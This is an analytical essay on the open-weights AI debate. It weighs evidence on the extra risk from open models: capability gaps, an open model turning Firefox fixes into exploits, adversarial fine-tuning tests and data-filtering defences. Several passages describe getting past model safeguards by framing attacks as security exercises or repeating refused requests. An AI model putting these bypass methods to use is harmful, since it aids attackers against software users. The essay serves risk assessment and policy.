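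This test is stricter than the one in the FAQ, because an AI could help to make a weapon well before it was superhuman in general. It is also vague, because some models can already help a criminal a little, and Bengio did not say how much help is too much or who should decide. Developers would have to judge correctly before each release. The policy also works only if nearly every capable developer follows it, because one company that publishes comparable weights can undo the restraint of all the others. Xing made a similar objection, that keeping a model closed does not stop other people from using the technology.

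### Proof of safety before release

Tegmark wanted developers to prove that a system is safe before they release it, as drug makers must. He told Griffiths that drug companies had also once asked for trust, until medicines killed enough people that governments stopped relying on self-regulation. He thought the approval rules were why biotechnology was thriving. Someone on stage, most likely Tegmark, said that AI needed the same reversal of the burden of proof, so that critics would no longer have to show that a system is dangerous.

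Like LeCun's comparison with turbojets, the comparison with medicine fits a closed service better than open weights, because regulators could not recall copies of the weights if their approval turned out to be wrong. Drug trials also mainly test whether a medicine harms patients who take it as directed, whereas the danger in Tegmark's mass shooter example comes from an AI that obeys a malicious user. An approval test for open weights would therefore have to cover what a malicious person could do with a modified copy.

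No developer could prove that this risk is zero, so a strict version of the rule would effectively ban releasing the weights of powerful models. Large companies with closed services would find it much easier to comply, as LeCun feared. A more practical version would limit the added risk, and regulators would then need to estimate how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success.

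## Evidence on the points that divide them

### What open models add to an attacker's means

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for estimating marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, lists its six steps:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Work out how much risk exists without open models.
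3. Work out which defences exist without them.
4. Produce evidence of the risk that releasing the weights adds.
5. Judge how hard it is to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to published work on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found too little research to say how much risk open models added. They also found that researchers who disagreed had often studied different steps. The debaters in Toronto likewise focused on different steps. Mitchell's points that recipes were already online and that institutions stood in the way belong to steps 2 and 3, whereas Bengio and Tegmark argued mostly about steps 4 and 5, for models that nobody had built. The 2024 finding that the risk had been poorly measured did not show that it was low, and is now mainly of historical interest because it concerned much weaker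 models.

OpenAI ran a more direct test before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible, as a well-equipped attacker might. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and gave it a web browser. For cyber security, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that fell below the level OpenAI calls "High" capability in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it did not go far beyond what they could already do.

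The design is good because it tests a modified copy of the model. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and a high test score is not the same as a successful attack. The comparison with other open models would also be a flawed rule for later releases. If twenty releases in a row each raised an attacker's chance of success by 5%, each would look marginal, but together they would raise it by about 165%.

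For cyber security, stronger evidence of added risk arrived in October 2026. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released in August by the Chinese company Z.ai, to attack the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code of its security fixes before the updated browser reaches users. The model had to identify the flaw from the fix, then build a web page that exploited it. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Loading the page was enough to let an attacker read files on the visitor's computer.

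Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Preparing the experiment cost over $100,000, and a similar sum spent on Google's Chrome produced no successful attack. Even so, this meaningfully increases what an unskilled attacker can do, because such work used to require either a lot of time and expertise or special access to a closed model. It probably adds much less for an intelligence service that already employs experts.

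The public evidence on biology is thinner. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models tested for comparison. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which the same model refused none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. These results show that the model will answer such questions, but not how much its answers would help someone in a laboratory, which the marginal risk depends on.

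### How long defenders have

The leading companies keep their best models closed, so defenders have some time between when a capability first appears and when anyone can download it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay on a common index of test scores. For each major open model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the open model's weights became public. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

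Defenders had slightly less time than 93 days. Their head start ended when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after a closed model first reached the same score. The 93-day figure will keep growing until someone releases a better open model.

In cyber security the gap seems to be wider. In October 2026, Barry of the research group Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the group's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. As with Kimi, the head start was shorter than the gap, because the two GPT models were only about four or five months old when Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August.

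In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One network required 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on the short tasks and almost seven months before it on the simulated network. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months, so closed models' lead seems to be shrinking.

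The table shows what each estimate would mean for an organisation that needs four months to fix its systems and starts on the day a closed model with a new ability comes out.

| Estimate | Gap | Position after four months of repairs |
|---|---|---|
| All abilities, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release (Raschka) | about 2 months | exposed for about 2 months |
| All abilities, on 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | about 3 months | exposed for about 1 month |
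| Cyber, GLM-5.3 at release (from Epoch AI's scores) | 4–5 months | 0–1 month to spare |
| Cyber, GLM-5.2 at release (AISI) | 4–7 months | 0–3 months to spare |
| Cyber, in October 2026 (Barry) | 6–7 months | 2–3 months to spare |

The cyber rows are more relevant to this organisation than the overall ones, but none of the gaps is long enough to allow much delay in starting. Other estimates of the overall gap are somewhat longer than Raschka's. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), which favours open models, gives about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may have trained their models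 on material resembling the public tests, in which case the real gap is longer than most of these figures.

Defenders with early access to a model can find many flaws before similar abilities spread. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to build complex cyberattacks on its own, only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone. Anthropic published this account and competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in presenting restricted release as a success.

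But finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix, and the Firefox experiment showed that an open model can turn a published fix into an attack in less than two days. An organisation that takes four months to install the update would be exposed for nearly all of that time, however far open models lag behind closed ones.

Both sides can use these figures. Defenders had a head start only because the leading developers did not publish their weights, which supports Bengio. But the head start was short, and other companies ended it, which supports Eric Xing's objection at Davos that keeping one model closed does not stop the technology from spreading.

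### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

For much of 2026, the visible gains went to defence. Software makers issued fixes at record rates over the summer without a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still gave a similar account at the start of November. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, noted that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

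Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be true if attacks had increased by much less than the number of flaws found. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) gives no count, so the size of the rise is unclear.

The attackers used software that security professionals had designed to test their clients' defences. They ran it with either cheap open models or model access bought from illegal resellers. Open weights therefore contributed to the rise, but the NCSC did not say how much. The resellers also show that a closed service does not keep every criminal out.

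According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited known kinds of weakness, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. They were also noisy and so easy to detect, though later versions may be stealthier. The agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This fits Mitchell's view that existing institutions and defences can withstand a lot of misuse, at least for organisations that follow the advice. Many do not, and a cheap tool that searches everywhere is more likely to find them.

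LeCun expected good people to have the better AI, and in 2026 he was partly right, because the selected defenders had Mythos Preview months before attackers could download anything similar. But they had it first because Anthropic restricted access, a policy he does not recommend. Better AI may also not have been enough to protect them. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, said in September that AI was likely to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems were not yet reliable. An attacker loses little if an AI agent makes a mistake, but a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network can do serious harm.

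All of this is weak evidence about biological weapons, and the differences don't all favour one side. An AI can test a cyberattack on a copy of the target thousands of times and see at once whether it worked. Someone making a pathogen has to do slow physical experiments, with materials and manual skills that a model can't supply. A six-month capability gap in software could therefore correspond to a much longer delay in biology, or to no usable capability at all. But defence is also slower. Mozilla can send a repair to Firefox users within days, while people can't be immunised against a new pathogen that quickly.

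Cyberattacks are common enough for an agency to notice a change within months, but years without a rare catastrophe are only weak evidence that the risk is low. Nearly four years have passed since LLaMA's weights leaked, without an AI-assisted biological catastrophe. If the annual risk had been constant, this record would rule out, at the 95% confidence level, only a risk above about 55% per year. Nobody in the debate proposed a figure near that high for existing models. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber tests.

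### Whether safeguards can survive release

Many of the safeguards on current open models barely work even before anyone changes the weights. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Ament and colleagues met no refusals when they described their Firefox attacks as a security exercise. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, occasionally refused a task but complied when the request was repeated a few times. These failures partly reflect how little effort the developers made, and they do not prove that lasting safeguards are impossible.

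Fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals because the underlying knowledge remains in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether a developer could leave dangerous knowledge out from the start. The researchers removed text related to biological threats from the training data, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on such text.

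The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had usually failed within a few dozen steps. The filtering did not noticeably harm the models' unrelated abilities. This is the best evidence that a safeguard can keep working after a model is released, and it gives some support to LeCun's view that engineering can make open models safer.

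The study has two important limits. Its models were small, and a much larger one might reconstruct the missing facts from the general biology it has learned. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. OpenAI gave its altered gpt-oss a web browser for this kind of use, and a real attacker could do the same.

Filtering is also likely to work better for biology than for cyber security. A developer can drop papers on dangerous pathogens and still have a useful general model. The skills that GLM-5.3 used against Firefox, such as reading code, diagnosing crashes and trying another approach, are those of a good programmer, and customers want them. AISI concluded in July 2026 that no current approach guarantees safety, but that several could reduce the risk, especially in combination.

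### Withholding research on cryptography

The hardest case for open research arose in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said in a joint statement that they had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and that they would not publish their methods (Anthropic, 2026). They saw no immediate threat to the public, but urged everyone to adopt newer codes that rely on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. They also moved their own switch, previously several years away, up to the first half of 2027.

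Bengio's example of the virus sequence fits this case well. A competent reader might be able to use a published method without training a model or buying a data centre. The companies can still publish the method once people have replaced the vulnerable codes.

Anthropic did not withhold all of its cryptographic research. It had recently published papers on lattices, a branch of mathematics used in newer codes, and says the weaknesses it withheld are unrelated to them. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, describes the announced result as an algorithm that could, in theory, solve some of the puzzles behind a new generation of codes. Publishing a weakness early in a code's life gives its designers a chance to replace the code, but if it already protects existing systems, publication could help attackers before those systems switch to another code.

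Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, wants careful disclosure but no slowdown in research. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. LeCun had similarly told Nicholas Thompson that rivals would get the West's ideas anyway, after a delay. He took this as a reason to publish, but a delay is extremely valuable when millions of systems need new codes.

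Secrecy prevents most cryptographers from checking the findings or helping to work out which systems are at risk. For now, two companies and the governments that they or Washington have informed know more about the weaknesses than everyone whose data depends on those codes. This is the kind of concentration of power LeCun warned about, even if the reasons for it are good.

### LeCun's five-year prediction

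Nearly all the AI systems in these studies descend from the kind of language model that LeCun bet in 2023 would disappear within five years. Such models have since become much more capable and more widely used, though a different design could still replace them before the five years end in 2028. At the time of the debate, Bengio did not consider GPT-4 dangerous by itself. Three years later, an open model could break into a current browser for $1,000.

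Some of LeCun's criticisms still have support. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, no model reliably met its standards, and they did worst on open-ended tasks such as designing informative experiments. LeCun could also argue that systems that use tools and test their own work are no longer the plain language models he had in mind. That might defend his prediction, but it would not help his case for open weights, which depended on such models being too limited to do great harm.
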